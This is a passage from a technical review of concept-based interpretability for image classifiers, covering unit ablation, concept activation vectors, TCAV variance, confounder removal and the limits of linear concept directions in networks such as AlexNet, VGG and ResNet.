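Ski resorts are typical of the 365 categories. On average, removing the 20 most important units for a category reduced the accuracy on it to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points. Each category thus depends on about 4% of the layer's units, though different categories share some of them. Most of the units with the highest IoU mattered to many categories, which is expected if a tree detector helps to recognise every scene with trees.

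Setting 20 or 492 units to zero might produce activations that no photograph would, so the network's response could be misleading. Bau and colleagues also report a test without this problem. They changed the pixels of a ski resort photograph so slightly that the two versions looked the same, but the network labelled the new one "bedroom". The units for snow, mountains, houses and trees responded less, while units for beds, heads and sofas responded to objects that weren't there. In 1,000 such attacks on various categories, the units that changed most were those that ablation had identified as important to the old and new categories.

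### Do selective units matter more than others?

The AlexNet experiments were a reply to Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, who had questioned whether selective units deserve so much attention. They measured how strongly a unit prefers one category by

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for its favourite category and μ_rest is its average for all the others. A unit that responds equally to everything scores 0, and one that responds to a single category scores 1. Morcos and colleagues then switched off each unit and measured how much the network's average error increased.

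Morcos and colleagues compared units' selectivity with their importance in three networks: a small fully connected network for MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network without residual connections for CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. Selectivity was nearly unrelated to importance in the MNIST network, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers of both the CIFAR-10 network and the ResNet showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units may even harm a network, and that studying them may be misleading.

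Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in AlexNet. Removing a selective unit tended to reduce overall accuracy less than removing an unselective one. But in the category that each removal harmed most, removing a selective unit reduced accuracy more.

Average accuracy over all categories is a poor measure of the importance of a unit that matters to only a few of them. Suppose that one category out of 365 depends entirely on unit A, while unit B contributes half a percentage point of accuracy to every category. Removing A leaves the network unable to recognize that one category but lowers average accuracy by at most 0.27 points. Removing B lowers it by 0.5 points, so B looks more important.

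This explanation works better for ImageNet, with its 1,000 categories, than for CIFAR-10. With only ten categories, losing one completely would lower overall accuracy by up to 10 points, which should be easy to see. Batch normalisation may partly explain why no such drop appeared. Morcos and colleagues used it in their convolutional networks and found that it makes units less selective and the network less sensitive to losing them. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that adding it to AlexNet reduced the damage to the worst-hit categories. Randomly switching off half of the conv5 units during training reduced the damage much further, but also left far fewer units that matched a concept. Training therefore partly determines how much a plain network depends on single units.

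Moreover, a unit can detect a concept without being highly selective for any one category. A bed detector, for example, responds to bedrooms, hotel rooms and youth hostels, so it may be only modestly selective for any one of them. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure selectivity for features such as beds.

A small loss after ablation doesn't prove that the network didn't use the unit, because another unit may do the same job. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, found this kind of redundancy in a small fully connected network that classifies digits. Removing one pair of units made the network misclassify more than half of the examples of one digit. The network had classified all of these examples correctly when either unit was removed alone.

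They also studied a VGG-19 with batch normalisation, this time removing groups of similar filters. The damage varied by layer and category, and some categories improved. In another test, they removed about 80% of the filters in one layer, in steps, and retrained the later layers after each step. The share of photographs with the right label among the network's top five guesses ended less than 4 percentage points below its original value. Because the later layers were retrained, this result shows how much information the remaining filters carry, not whether the original network relied on the removed ones. Testing that reliance requires ablation without retraining.

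### Adding a smile in VGG-19

Ablation tests what happens without a unit. Upchurch, Gardner and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Feature Interpolation for Image Content Changes*, tested what happens when one adds a concept's vector. They worked with VGG-19, a 19-layer version of VGG, which they took as it was after training on ImageNet. To make the man in a photograph x smile, their method works as follows:

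1. Choose 100 photographs of smiling men and 100 of frowning men, in both cases the ones most similar to x.
2. Run them through VGG-19 and record the activations φ of three layers, conv3_1, conv4_1 and conv5_1, as one long list.
3. Average the activations of each set and subtract: w = mean φ(smiling) − mean φ(frowning).
4. Add a multiple of this vector to the activations of the original photograph: φ(x) + αw.
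5. Search for a picture z whose own activations come as close as possible to this sum.

The last step starts from some picture and adjusts its pixels to minimise

½ ‖φ(x) + αw − φ(z)‖² + λR(z)

where R(z) is large if neighbouring pixels differ a lot, which discourages noisy pictures. The search is necessary because VGG-19 has no exact inverse. A colour picture of 200×200 pixels consists of 120,000 numbers, but the three layers turn it into about a million. Most lists of a million numbers are not the activations of any picture, so there was no guarantee that φ(x) + αw would be close to one that is.

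Upchurch and colleagues tested the method with six changes on 38 photographs of men. They compared it with AEGAN, which was trained specifically to generate and edit pictures and also edits by adding vectors. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 136 people chose the result that better showed the change while keeping the man recognisable. They preferred the VGG-19 version by 12 to 1 overall. The ratio was lowest for making someone older (4.6 to 1) and highest for adding glasses (38 to 1).

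This result is impressive for a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, not to draw faces. But the ratio only compares the two methods and doesn't measure how often the edit succeeded. A method could outperform a poor alternative 12 to 1 and still produce many bad pictures.

The method requires all the faces to be in the same position, with eyes and mouths lined up, because activations from moustaches in different places don't reinforce each other when averaged. This suggests that the vector describes a moustache at a particular place in the image, not moustaches in general. For the same reason, the method cannot rotate an object or change its shape, and edited pictures of shoes with different outlines showed ghostly double edges.

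Upchurch and colleagues also used the method to fill in missing parts of pictures, by adding the average difference between complete and masked photographs. It worked well when the centre of a face was missing, but did worse than a purpose-built generator when half of the picture was missing. It also sometimes failed to complete glasses whose stems were still visible.

Each photograph also gets its own vector, based on its 100 nearest neighbours in each set. When the researchers used many more neighbours to fill in a face, one result had a nose with two tips, because the average mixed faces turned left with faces turned right. The experiment therefore supports a local form of composability, in which a smile shifts the activations of similar, aligned faces by roughly the same vector. It doesn't show that one vector would work for all faces.

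Even so, deep feature interpolation is closer than TCAV to the steering of language models. In steering, researchers add a vector to a transformer's activations and observe how its output changes. In both methods, unlike in TCAV, researchers move the activations by a definite amount, often along the difference between two averages, and judge the change by its visible result.

Steering lets the later layers process the changed activations, whereas Upchurch and colleagues worked backwards from them to a picture and did not look at VGG-19's category scores. If the picture's activations closely match the target, however, the layers after conv5_1 must respond to the shifted activations much as they would to that picture. The experiment therefore makes it plausible that one could steer VGG-19 with such vectors, but it doesn't show which categories' scores would rise or fall.

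### Removing a concept to correct a classifier

Recent work uses CAVs to correct classifiers that rely on a confounder, a feature that correlates with a category in the training photographs but isn't part of it. For example, photographs of harmless moles often show a coloured plaster, so a network may learn to treat a plaster as a sign that the mole is harmless.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, explain three ways to use a CAV against a confounder. The first, P-ClArC, replaces the activations a at one layer with

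a′ = a − [v · (a − z)] v

where v is the confounder's CAV, scaled to length one, and z is the average activation of photographs without the confounder. Afterwards v · a′ = v · z for every photograph, so the later layers can no longer tell photographs apart along v. Everything perpendicular to v stays the same.

A second method, A-ClArC, uses the same formula but takes z from photographs that have the confounder. Every photograph then seems to contain it, and further training teaches the later layers to ignore it. The third, RR-ClArC, trains the network with an extra penalty instead of editing the activations. The penalty is essentially the square of the sensitivity that TCAV uses, and it pushes the slope of the category scores along v towards zero.

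Delzer and Bender tested the first and third methods on 18-layer ResNets. They trained each network on 800 images. The confounder appeared in 98% of the images in one category and 2% of those in the other, so its presence or absence almost always identified the category. They then measured accuracy separately for images with and without the confounder in each category and averaged the four results.

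| Task | Confounder | Before | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark or bright square | Brightness of background | 51.1% | 78.6% | 79.6% |
| Smiling or not | Strength of watermark | 51.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% |
| Blond or not | Gender | 72.7% | 74.4% | 74.5% |
| Cancer or healthy tissue | Hospital's colour tint | 55.3% | 72.1% | 81.3% |

The corrections helped in all four cases, but only slightly when the confounder was gender. A method that generates new training images instead of using CAVs reached 79.1% in that case, so a larger gain was possible. Gender shows in many features of a face, and a single direction may not capture them all. The gains can't be credited to the vectors alone, because Delzer and Bender trained the networks further after applying either method. In a second version of the tissue task, accuracy barely changed with RR-ClArC, from 75.4% to 75.1%.

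In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, the most relevant recent study for plain networks, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) tested VGG-16, a 50-layer ResNet and a vision transformer. They looked for plasters, rulers and skin markings in photographs of moles and for pacemakers in chest X-rays. In both VGG-16 and the ResNet, CAVs were generally better than the best single unit at picking out the images that contained these features. A CAV at VGG-16's tenth convolutional layer found pacemakers that the dataset's labels had missed, but CAVs in early layers failed to detect pacemakers.

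Pahde and colleagues report reducing reliance on such features in all three architectures. They used the CAV methods and, for features with a clear location, another method that penalises the network for relying on the marked pixels. Correction with CAVs can therefore work in networks without residual connections, such as VGG-16, although this result doesn't show whether residual connections make it easier.

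Removing a direction can also do harm. P-ClArC changes every photograph, including those without the confounder, and it removes part of any useful concept whose direction isn't perpendicular to v. Pahde and colleagues call this "collateral damage" and point to a variant that changes only photographs in which the CAV detects the confounder. In one comparison in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026), P-ClArC shrank the accuracy gap between images with and without a misleading pattern to 0.23 points, but accuracy on both kinds was only about 17%.

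The outcome also depends on whether v represents the confounder. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that CAVs from accurate linear probes often rely heavily on features that only co-occur with the concept. Removing such a CAV could delete a harmless feature that co-occurs with the confounder and leave the confounder in place.

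## How much a concept vector changes with the sample, and how easily it is misled

Correcting a classifier with a CAV only works if the CAV points in the right direction, which depends on the images the user collected. A CAV is an estimate, and it can be unstable because the sample is small or the fitting method is noisy, which would cause trouble in any network. It can also be unstable because the network has no single direction for the concept. Only this last problem would count against the claim that plain networks represent concepts linearly.

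### How fast the vector settles

In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Julia Wenkmann and Damien Garreau keep the concept images fixed and ask how much the CAV changes when someone draws a new set of N random images. If the CAV is a difference between two averages, basic statistics gives the answer:

Var(v) = tr(Σ) / N

Here Var(v) is the sum of the variances of all the CAV's entries, Σ is the covariance matrix of the random images' activations, and tr(Σ) is the sum of its diagonal entries. Using ten times as many random images divides the variance by ten.

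A classifier's weights have no such simple formula. For logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, Wenkmann and Garreau prove that

√N (v_N − v_∞) → Normal(0, C)

where v_N is the CAV from N random images, v_∞ is the vector it settles on, and C is a fixed covariance matrix. The variance therefore again falls as 1/N. They derive similar results for SVMs.

The theorem rests on four assumptions:

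1. Some random images lie in every direction from the average of the concept images.
2. The classifier's constant b falls as random images come to outnumber concept images, so that N · e^b approaches a fixed value.
3. v_N approaches a fixed vector v_∞.
4. Very large activations are rare enough for certain averages to be finite.

The third assumption is the strongest, because the theorem assumes that the CAV converges and derives only the rate. The vector it converges to still includes any accidental feature of the concept images, such as the savannah in the earlier example.

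The main image experiments used a 50-layer ResNet and the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted". For each N from 10 to 300, Wenkmann and Garreau computed 50 CAVs from different random images, and they repeated the whole procedure ten times. They then fitted curves of the form a/N + b to the variance. Their curves for the network's second stage give these values:

| Method | Fitted curve | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 300 |
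|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 7.71/N + 0.100 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Linear SVM | 3.01/N + 0.488 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Difference of averages | 7.24/N + 0.011 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

If the variance fell exactly as 1/N, it would drop by a factor of 30 between N = 10 and N = 300. It dropped by a factor of 21 for the difference of averages, 7 for logistic regression, and 1.6 for the SVM, the default in the original TCAV code. Collecting more random images therefore helped the SVM much less than the theory suggests. The theorem describes the exact solution of the fitting problem, but the SVM code approximates it with a random search, which may add noise that doesn't shrink with N.

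Wenkmann and Garreau report comparable behaviour in GoogLeNet, MobileNetV3 and a vision transformer, but they publish image-classifier curves only for the ResNet. The logistic regression curve for an early layer of the image encoder in CLIP, a vision-language model, is 6.72/N + 0.079, close to the ResNet's. In BERT, a language transformer, it is 4.02/N + 0.121. The similarity suggests that most of this instability comes from the estimator rather than the architecture.

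The network still affects how many images a user needs. Let d be the difference between the true averages of the concept and random images. In a space with many dimensions, sampling error is nearly perpendicular to d, so the cosine between the estimated and the settled direction is roughly

1 / √(1 + tr(Σ) / (N‖d‖²))

If tr(Σ) is 100 times ‖d‖², then 100 random images give a cosine of 0.71 and 900 give 0.95. A network that separates the concept less clearly from the general spread of its activations needs more images for the same accuracy. A comparison of plain and residual networks should therefore measure tr(Σ)/‖d‖² in both, or use enough images to make sampling error negligible.

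More random images also can't remove the uncertainty due to the choice of concept images. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, treat both sets as random samples. For a difference of averages, the covariance of the CAV is then

Σ_random / n_random + Σ_concept / n_concept

If the concept and random sets have equal spread and 50 images each, the variance is proportional to 1/50 + 1/50 = 0.04. Raising the number of random images to 5,000 reduces this sum only to 0.0202, about half. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the CAV in the 50-layer ResNet also became more stable as they added concept images.

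### Why the score can stay noisy

The sensitivity of a class score is a weighted sum of the CAV's entries, so its variance also falls as 1/N. But the TCAV score depends only on how many sensitivities are positive. If a photograph's sensitivity is near zero, a tiny change in the CAV can flip its sign.

Consider three photographs of zebras whose sensitivities would settle at 0.30, 0.02 and 0 with unlimited random images. With N images, let the sampling error have a standard deviation of 1/√N, which is 0.2 for N = 25 and 0.02 for N = 2,500. The chance that each photograph counts as positive is then:

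| Settled sensitivity | N = 25 | N = 2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 93% | 100% |
| 0.02 | 54% | 84% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |

However large N is, the third photograph's measured sensitivity is equally likely to be positive or negative, although it gets ever closer to zero. The sign for the second photograph eventually becomes stable, but this takes far more images than for the first.

Using more zebra photographs may not help either, because they all share one CAV. For example, a set of 100 photographs might include 60 with clearly positive sensitivities, 20 with clearly negative ones, and 20 with the same gradient and a settled sensitivity of zero. The last 20 all change sign together, so the TCAV score is either 0.6 or 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If they changed sign independently, the standard deviation would be only about 0.02.

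Wenkmann and Garreau conclude that the variance of the TCAV score need not fall to zero as N grows. This requires sensitivities that settle at exactly zero, but small sensitivities can produce a similar pattern over a limited range of N. The remaining noise was modest in the 50-layer ResNet. With logistic regression, the curves for two stages imply that the score's standard deviation fell from 0.07 to 0.04 in one stage and from 0.09 to 0.03 in the other between N = 10 and N = 300. For one layer of BERT, the fitted curve levels off at a standard deviation of 0.15, which is enough to turn a score of 0.65 into 0.5.

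### Many noisy vectors or one good one

Kim and colleagues averaged the TCAV scores of many CAVs. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend doing the same, with a modest number of random images per CAV, because averaging s independent scores divides the variance by s. To get a vector for other uses, such as removing a confounder, they recommend computing a single CAV from all the images as a difference of averages.

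*α-TCAV* disagrees with the first recommendation, because splitting a fixed number of images makes each CAV noisier and moves the average score towards 0.5. For example, if a photograph has a settled sensitivity of 0.1 and the same sampling error as before, one CAV trained on 400 images has a 98% chance of giving a positive sign. With the images split into 16 sets of 25, each CAV has only a 69% chance. The average score will then be about 0.69, so a concept that reliably raises the class score will appear to have a mixed effect.

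The proposed alternative is to replace the yes-or-no count with a soft vote. For photograph i with sensitivity S_i, the vote is

Φ(κ · S_i / τ_i)

where τ_i is the standard deviation of S_i due to sampling, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and κ controls how sharply the vote changes near zero. The class's score is the average vote. With κ = 1, the vote is the probability that the settled sensitivity is positive, assuming normally distributed errors and no prior preference for either sign. A sensitivity of 0.01 with τ = 0.02 contributes Φ(0.5) = 0.69, and one of −0.01 contributes 0.31. Under the original rule they would contribute 1 and 0.

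If the CAV is a difference of averages, the user can easily estimate τ_i without computing a covariance matrix with 200,704 rows. The user takes the dot product of each image's activations with photograph i's gradient, computes the variance of these products within each set, divides each variance by the number of images in that set, and adds the two results.

A soft vote with κ = 1 reduces the noise for neutral photographs but doesn't remove it. If the settled sensitivity is zero, S_i/τ_i has a standard normal distribution whatever the sample size, so the vote is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Its variance is 1/12, a third of the 1/4 for a coin flip. A smaller κ reduces the noise further but also moves clear votes towards 0.5. Setting κ to 1/√(s − 1) gives the same expected score as averaging s separate CAVs, with no larger variance. For a neutral photograph and s = 5, the variance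 is 0.032, compared with 0.05 for averaging.

*α-TCAV* tested ten attributes and ten species on an 18-layer ResNet with a new bird-species classifier on top. For each setting, the researchers drew 250 sets of images and computed each CAV from 40, 160 or 400 images. The original TCAV score varied most, and the soft vote that matches the average of five CAVs varied least. But the variance of every method, including the original score, fell as the sample grew, so sensitivities of exactly zero can't have been the main source of noise. The soft votes ranked the concepts almost exactly as the hard votes did.

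The results also depended on how the researchers weighted the species. They computed one reference vector from all images with and without an attribute, pooled across species. For the other, they compared images within each species and averaged the results, so that a common species with that attribute couldn't dominate. The share of photographs with positive sensitivities sometimes differed considerably between the two. Soft votes, which account for sampling error, can't correct a vector that partly represents species instead of the attribute.

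### Classifier weights and differences of averages

Some of the apparent variety among CAV methods is only a difference in scale. PatternCAV is another name for the difference of averages. FastCAV subtracts the average of both sets together, instead of the random images' average, from that of the concept images. Schnoor and colleagues show that

v_Fast = n_random / (n_random + n_concept) · v_Pattern

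so the two methods always give the same direction. Once the user scales both vectors to length one, their TCAV scores are identical.

Ridge regression, a linear classifier that penalises the squared length of its weights, gives nearly the same direction as the two simpler methods if the two sets are equally large and the penalty is strong. With a weaker penalty, it can give a different one. Schnoor and colleagues confirmed on synthetic data that its error rate approaches that of the simpler methods as the penalty grows. They also found that the predicted and measured distributions of the classifier's output matched closely in an 18-layer ResNet.

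A small example shows why a classifier's direction might differ from the difference of averages. Suppose unit 1 in a layer responds to stripes plus brightness and unit 2 responds to brightness alone. Subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 isolates stripes, so a good classifier's weights are proportional to (1, −1). If both sets of images are equally bright on average, the difference of averages points along (1, 0). If the zebra score has the gradient (1, 2), it falls along (1, −1), since 1 − 2 = −1, and rises along (1, 0).

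In this example, the difference of averages better shows how stripes affect the units, because adding stripes to an image raises unit 1 and doesn't change unit 2. The classifier is better at detecting stripes. If the striped images are also brighter, the difference of averages includes brightness, but the classifier's direction still cancels it out. The two methods can disagree even when the network has a direction for stripes.

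The difference of averages is more stable than a trained classifier and faster to compute. Schmalwasser and colleagues measured an average speed-up of about 46 times over classifier training. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) also uses differences of averages to explain convolutional networks and vision transformers, citing Martin and Weller's finding that they are more robust to perturbations than SVMs.

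### When the images change

The 1/N law applies only to repeated draws from one collection of random images. Replacing ordinary photographs with drawings or pure noise shifts the average of the random set, which shifts the difference of averages by the same amount in the opposite direction, however many images each set contains. Schnoor and colleagues point out that the choice of collection is rather arbitrary and that earlier work had mostly overlooked it.

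As Wenkmann and Garreau note, Ramaswamy and colleagues found in 2023 that CAVs for the same concept can have low cosine similarity if they come from different image collections.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, measured how scores change with the images in a plain network, VGG-16. They inserted a microscope-lens artefact into 40% of the melanoma photographs and then trained the network to diagnose skin conditions. They then added a timestamp to some of the test photographs that had the lens artefact. No training photograph had the timestamp, so the network couldn't have learned it as a sign of melanoma.

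The researchers kept the network fixed and raised the correlation between the timestamp and the lens from 0.32 to 0.95 by changing only how often they appeared together. They measured each concept's importance as the distance of its TCAV score from 0.5, divided by the sum of these distances for all 18 concepts and diagnoses. The timestamp's share varied between 0.5% and 11% across test sets when the CAVs came from a classifier, but stayed at about 9% when they were differences of averages.

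The second result is more stable but not obviously more accurate, since an equal division among 18 items would give each only 5.6%. Rane and colleagues consider zero the correct value, which is reasonable for a test of what the network learned from its training data. But TCAV measures how the output responds to a direction. An unfamiliar timestamp might change the melanoma score by activating units for edges or text, even if the network never learned to use timestamps. The 9% could therefore reflect a real effect, but the network was the same every time, so the jumps between 0.5% and 11% can't.

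Rane and colleagues found a similar problem in a VGG-16 trained without the lens artefact. As they made the lens more common in the melanoma test photographs, its importance according to both kinds of CAV fluctuated but stayed high. Their own method, which divides the variance of a layer's activations among all the concepts at once, attributed less than 1% of the variance in the last two layers to the lens. The method's design partly explains this low figure, because it assigns any variance that several concepts share to the strongest of them.

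### Deliberately altered images

An attacker can mislead a TCAV user by subtly altering the concept images, without changing the network. Brown and Kvinge (2022) demonstrated this in GoogLeNet in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*. After they altered pictures of corgis, dumbbells and bubbly textures, all three concepts appeared more important to the "honeycomb" category in every layer they tested.

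Altered pictures can also have the opposite effect, making a relevant concept appear less important. They measured this with a version of the TCAV score that takes the size of the sensitivities into account. For "striped" and "zebra", the scores in four of GoogLeNet's modules ranged from 0.66 to 0.90 with unaltered pictures of stripes, and from 0.17 to 0.44 with altered ones. Random noise in the pictures had a much smaller effect in most modules, but in module 3b noise alone lowered the score from 0.90 to 0.62. Ordinary differences in image quality might therefore also change a concept's apparent importance.

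Brown and Kvinge also found large changes in an 18-layer ResNet trained on bird species. Pictures altered to mislead GoogLeNet lowered the "striped" score for zebras in MobileNetV2, which has residual connections, and in nearly every vision transformer block they tested.

More images or a better classifier might not solve this problem, because the altered images change the activations that any method must use to compute the CAV. The weakness therefore lies partly in how the networks respond to images, not only in the estimator. It also appears in networks with residual connections, so it isn't evidence that concept directions in plain networks are unusually fragile.

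## Where one direction does not capture a concept: layers, position, overlap and curvature

Collecting more images makes a CAV less noisy, but it doesn't help if the concept has no single direction. The network may represent a concept differently in two layers, or differently on the left and right of an image. The concept's direction may overlap with another concept's, or no flat boundary may separate the images that have the concept from those that don't.

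In *Explaining Explainability*, Angus Nicolson and colleagues tested whether CAVs differ between layers, overlap or depend on position. They created a dataset of artificial images, called Elements, so that they would know exactly how each class relates to each concept. Each image shows four objects, each with a colour, a shape and a texture. Every combination of two or three of these properties has its own class, such as "striped squares" or "spotted cyan triangles", so a network must recognise all the properties to do well.

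Their Elements network has no residual connections. It has six convolutional layers, each with batch normalisation and a ReLU, followed by averaging over positions and a linear layer. Their ImageNet tests used a 50-layer ResNet, which has residual connections.

### The same concept in two layers

Let f be the function that turns an earlier layer's activations into a later layer's. Nicolson and colleagues call a vector u in the earlier layer consistent with a vector v in the later one if adding u before f always has the same effect as adding v after it:

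f(a + u) = f(a) + v for every a

Differentiating both sides gives f′(a + u) = f′(a), so the slopes of f must repeat whenever a moves by u. Integrating gives

f(a) = Ma + b + g(a), where g(a + u) = g(a) and Mu = v

The function f must therefore be the sum of a linear function and a function g that repeats with period u. A single ReLU violates this condition, because adding 1 to its input raises its output by 1 if the input was 2, by 0.5 if the input was −0.5, and not at all if the input was −2.

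A function that stays constant along u also counts as periodic, so some nonlinear layers can meet the condition. Suppose a layer has two activations that are never negative, and the next layer computes a₁ and ReLU(a₂ − 1). Adding (1, 0) before this step always has the same effect as adding (1, 0) after it, even though the second unit is nonlinear. A plain network could therefore pass a concept on consistently. A residual connection offers another way to do this but doesn't guarantee it.

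Nicolson and colleagues measured how far real CAVs are from this ideal by the length of f(a + u) − (f(a) + v), using steps of about 1% of the average length of a layer's activations. For "striped" in the ResNet, the error was smaller than for CAVs from random photographs, so the layers' CAVs had something in common. But some error remained even when the researchers optimised v to minimise it. With squared error, the best v is the average shift that u causes, so the remaining error measures how much that shift varies from image to image.

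Different layers can also give contradictory TCAV scores. For each pair of a concept and a class, let p be the share of layers with significant scores whose score is above the average for random CAVs. The consistency score is |2p − 1|, which is 1 if all these layers agree and 0 if they split evenly. A score of 0.5 or less means that at least a quarter of them contradict the rest. This happened for 158 of 690 pairs on Elements (23%) and 13 of 96 on ImageNet (14%).

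So layers agree more often than not. If a concept's influence were positive or negative at random in each of eight layers, about 93% of pairs would show this much disagreement. But the result from a single layer can be misleading. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer of the Elements network and a negative one in the next, although CAVs for shapes were over 93% accurate in both.

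The Elements network and the ResNet differ in depth, training images, concepts and classes as well as in residual connections, so the percentages don't show that plain networks are less consistent.

One possible cause of the disagreement is that the CAVs represent different aspects of a concept. When Nicolson and colleagues adjusted images to match the ResNet's CAVs for "car", earlier layers produced box-like shapes and later layers produced recognisable sections of cars. A class could be sensitive to one but not the other.

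### Red triangles

To study overlap, Nicolson and colleagues trained the plain network on three versions of Elements with different rules for red objects and triangles. They then measured the cosine similarity between the CAVs for "red" and "triangle".

| Rule in the training images | Similarity of the two CAVs |
|---|---|
| Colours and shapes combine freely | No positive similarity |
| Every red object is a triangle | Slightly positive |
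| Every red object is a triangle, and every triangle is red | Nearly as high as between two CAVs for the same concept |

They computed TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles", which does not depend on colour. When colours and shapes combined freely, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores in several layers. When every red object was a triangle, "red" had a high score too. The network still recognised all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues consider it unlikely that the network used red, and call the score for "red" misleading.

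I think the score is probably misleading, but perfect accuracy doesn't prove that it is. If every red object is a triangle, red is a reliable clue to triangles, and a network could use it alongside shape without making a mistake. Striped red squares, which never appeared in the training images, would be a better test.

The images used to make the CAV may also contribute to the overlap. For "red", Nicolson and colleagues used images with only red objects, in combinations that occur in the dataset. If every red object in the dataset is a triangle, these images contain only red triangles. Suppose red shifts the activations along (1, 0) and triangles shift them along (0, 1). A CAV made from these images will point partly along both directions, even though they are orthogonal.

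The comparison images can have a similar effect. A CAV for red compares red objects with a mixture of all colours, which can by itself produce negative cosine similarities between the CAVs for different colours. If k colours have perpendicular directions of equal length, and each CAV is a difference of averages, the cosine similarity between two colours' CAVs is −1/(k − 1), which is −0.5 for three colours and −0.2 for six. Nicolson and colleagues found negative similarities between colour CAVs and interpret them as the network encoding that an object has only one colour. The similarities were weaker in the version of Elements with more colours, consistent with this formula, so much of the pattern may come from the comparison.

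In their test on a ResNet for skin cancer, CAVs for medical signs were only 50–65% accurate with random comparison images, and 60–75% accurate when the comparison images came from patients without the sign in question. But the CAV for "regular vascular structures" was then most similar to the one for "irregular vascular structures", probably because both used the same comparison images.

*Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) measured overlap between concepts in the activations themselves. In standard convolutional networks, the similarity between images of different concepts was on average 94% of the similarity between images of the same concept. A module that gives each concept its own axis lowered this to 35%. The 94% may exaggerate the overlap because activations are never negative after a ReLU, so the activation vectors of all images point in broadly similar directions.

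### Stripes on the left

Because Kim and colleagues flatten the layer, a CAV can represent "stripes on the left" instead of stripes in general if all its example images have stripes on the left. To make this visible, Nicolson and colleagues put the weights back into their original grid and computed the length of the CAV at each position:

S(i, j) = √( Σ_k v(i, j, k)² )

They call these values spatial norms. Where S(i, j) is near zero, the gradient at that position contributes almost nothing to the TCAV score.

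When objects could appear anywhere in the image, the spatial norms for "red" were, on average, uniform across it. When all the red objects were on one side, the norms were high on that side and low on the other. In the ResNet, individual CAVs for "striped" had uneven norms even when ordinary photographs were used. This pattern changed with each set of random images and disappeared in the average of 30 CAVs, so it looks like sampling noise.

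For the left-right test, Nicolson and colleagues trained a plain network on classes that depend on position, such as "striped triangles on the left". TCAV scores for this class were high for "stripes on the left" and "triangle on the left", but scores for the same concepts on the right often didn't differ significantly from chance. A positional CAV can therefore show that a network treats the two sides differently. They also found such differences in a 50-layer ResNet and, to a much smaller degree, in a vision transformer.

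Dependence on position is a weak objection to linear concepts, because it comes partly from flattening the activations. Net2Vec avoids this dependence by giving each unit one weight for all positions. Randomly flipping the example images also helped in the skin cancer network, where it made CAVs for dark borders more accurate, though their spatial norms remained lopsided.

### Concepts that no flat boundary separates

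A network with a linear readout must make its categories linearly separable to classify them well, but not other concepts. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, illustrate this with tigers, zebras, lions and cows. Suppose the last hidden layer has two units and gives these activations:

| | Second unit 0 | Second unit 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First unit 0 | Zebra | Cow |
| First unit 1 | Lion | Tiger |

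A straight line can separate any one animal from the other three, but no line separates the striped animals from the plain ones. A linear probe with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b would need b > 0 for zebras and w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 for tigers, so w₁ + w₂ + 2b would be positive. It would also need w₁ + b < 0 for lions and w₂ + b < 0 for cows, which would make the same sum negative.

Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore represent a concept as a region, which can have a curved boundary or several separate parts. They start from a measure of closeness between activations, such as κ(a, a′) = exp(−γ²‖a − a′‖²), and define the concept's density as

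ρ(a) = average of κ(a, a⁺) − average of κ(a, a⁻)

where a⁺ runs over the activations of images with the concept and a⁻ over those without it. The density is positive where images with the concept are more common nearby. To draw the boundary, they train an SVM that uses weighted sums of the same κ values.

They tested three plain networks: one with two convolutional layers that classifies handwritten digits, one with three that classifies heartbeats, and an Inception v3 fine-tuned to recognise 200 bird species. For each concept, they fitted regions and CAVs to 200 examples with the concept and 200 without, then tested them on new examples. Regions were substantially more accurate than CAVs, especially in later layers. In the last hidden layer of Inception v3, regions averaged 93% accuracy over 112 bird attributes. In a 50-layer ResNet, regions averaged 89% and CAVs 87%, a smaller gap than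 in Inception v3.

This could mean that linear boundaries suit plain networks less well, but there are other explanations. The digit network's last hidden layer has only five units, and a flat boundary in five dimensions can split at most six points in every possible way, fewer than the ten digits. Inception v3's last hidden layer has 2,048 units, enough to split the averages of 200 species in any way if they are in general position, so a lack of dimensions doesn't explain its gap. Some of that gap may come from the fitting, since Crabbé and van der Schaar used different procedures to train the linear classifiers and the SVMs.

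The bird attributes also give curved boundaries an advantage. Their labels come from a majority vote within each species, so "black wings" is in effect a list of species. A curved boundary can enclose each of these species separately, even if the network has no common representation of black wings.

Crabbé and van der Schaar also replace the TCAV score with the share of a class's images that fall inside the region. For birds, this share correlated at 0.86 with the true share of images showing the attribute, compared with 0.52 for TCAV. The comparison is unfair to TCAV, because the new score estimates that true share, while TCAV estimates how a concept affects the output.

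Mikriukov and colleagues point out that using a region instead of a flat boundary still doesn't cleanly separate concepts that overlap, such as "car" and "truck". A concept can also be represented by a subspace with several dimensions, which *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)* (2022) compares with single directions in VGG-16.

### Reading concepts with another network

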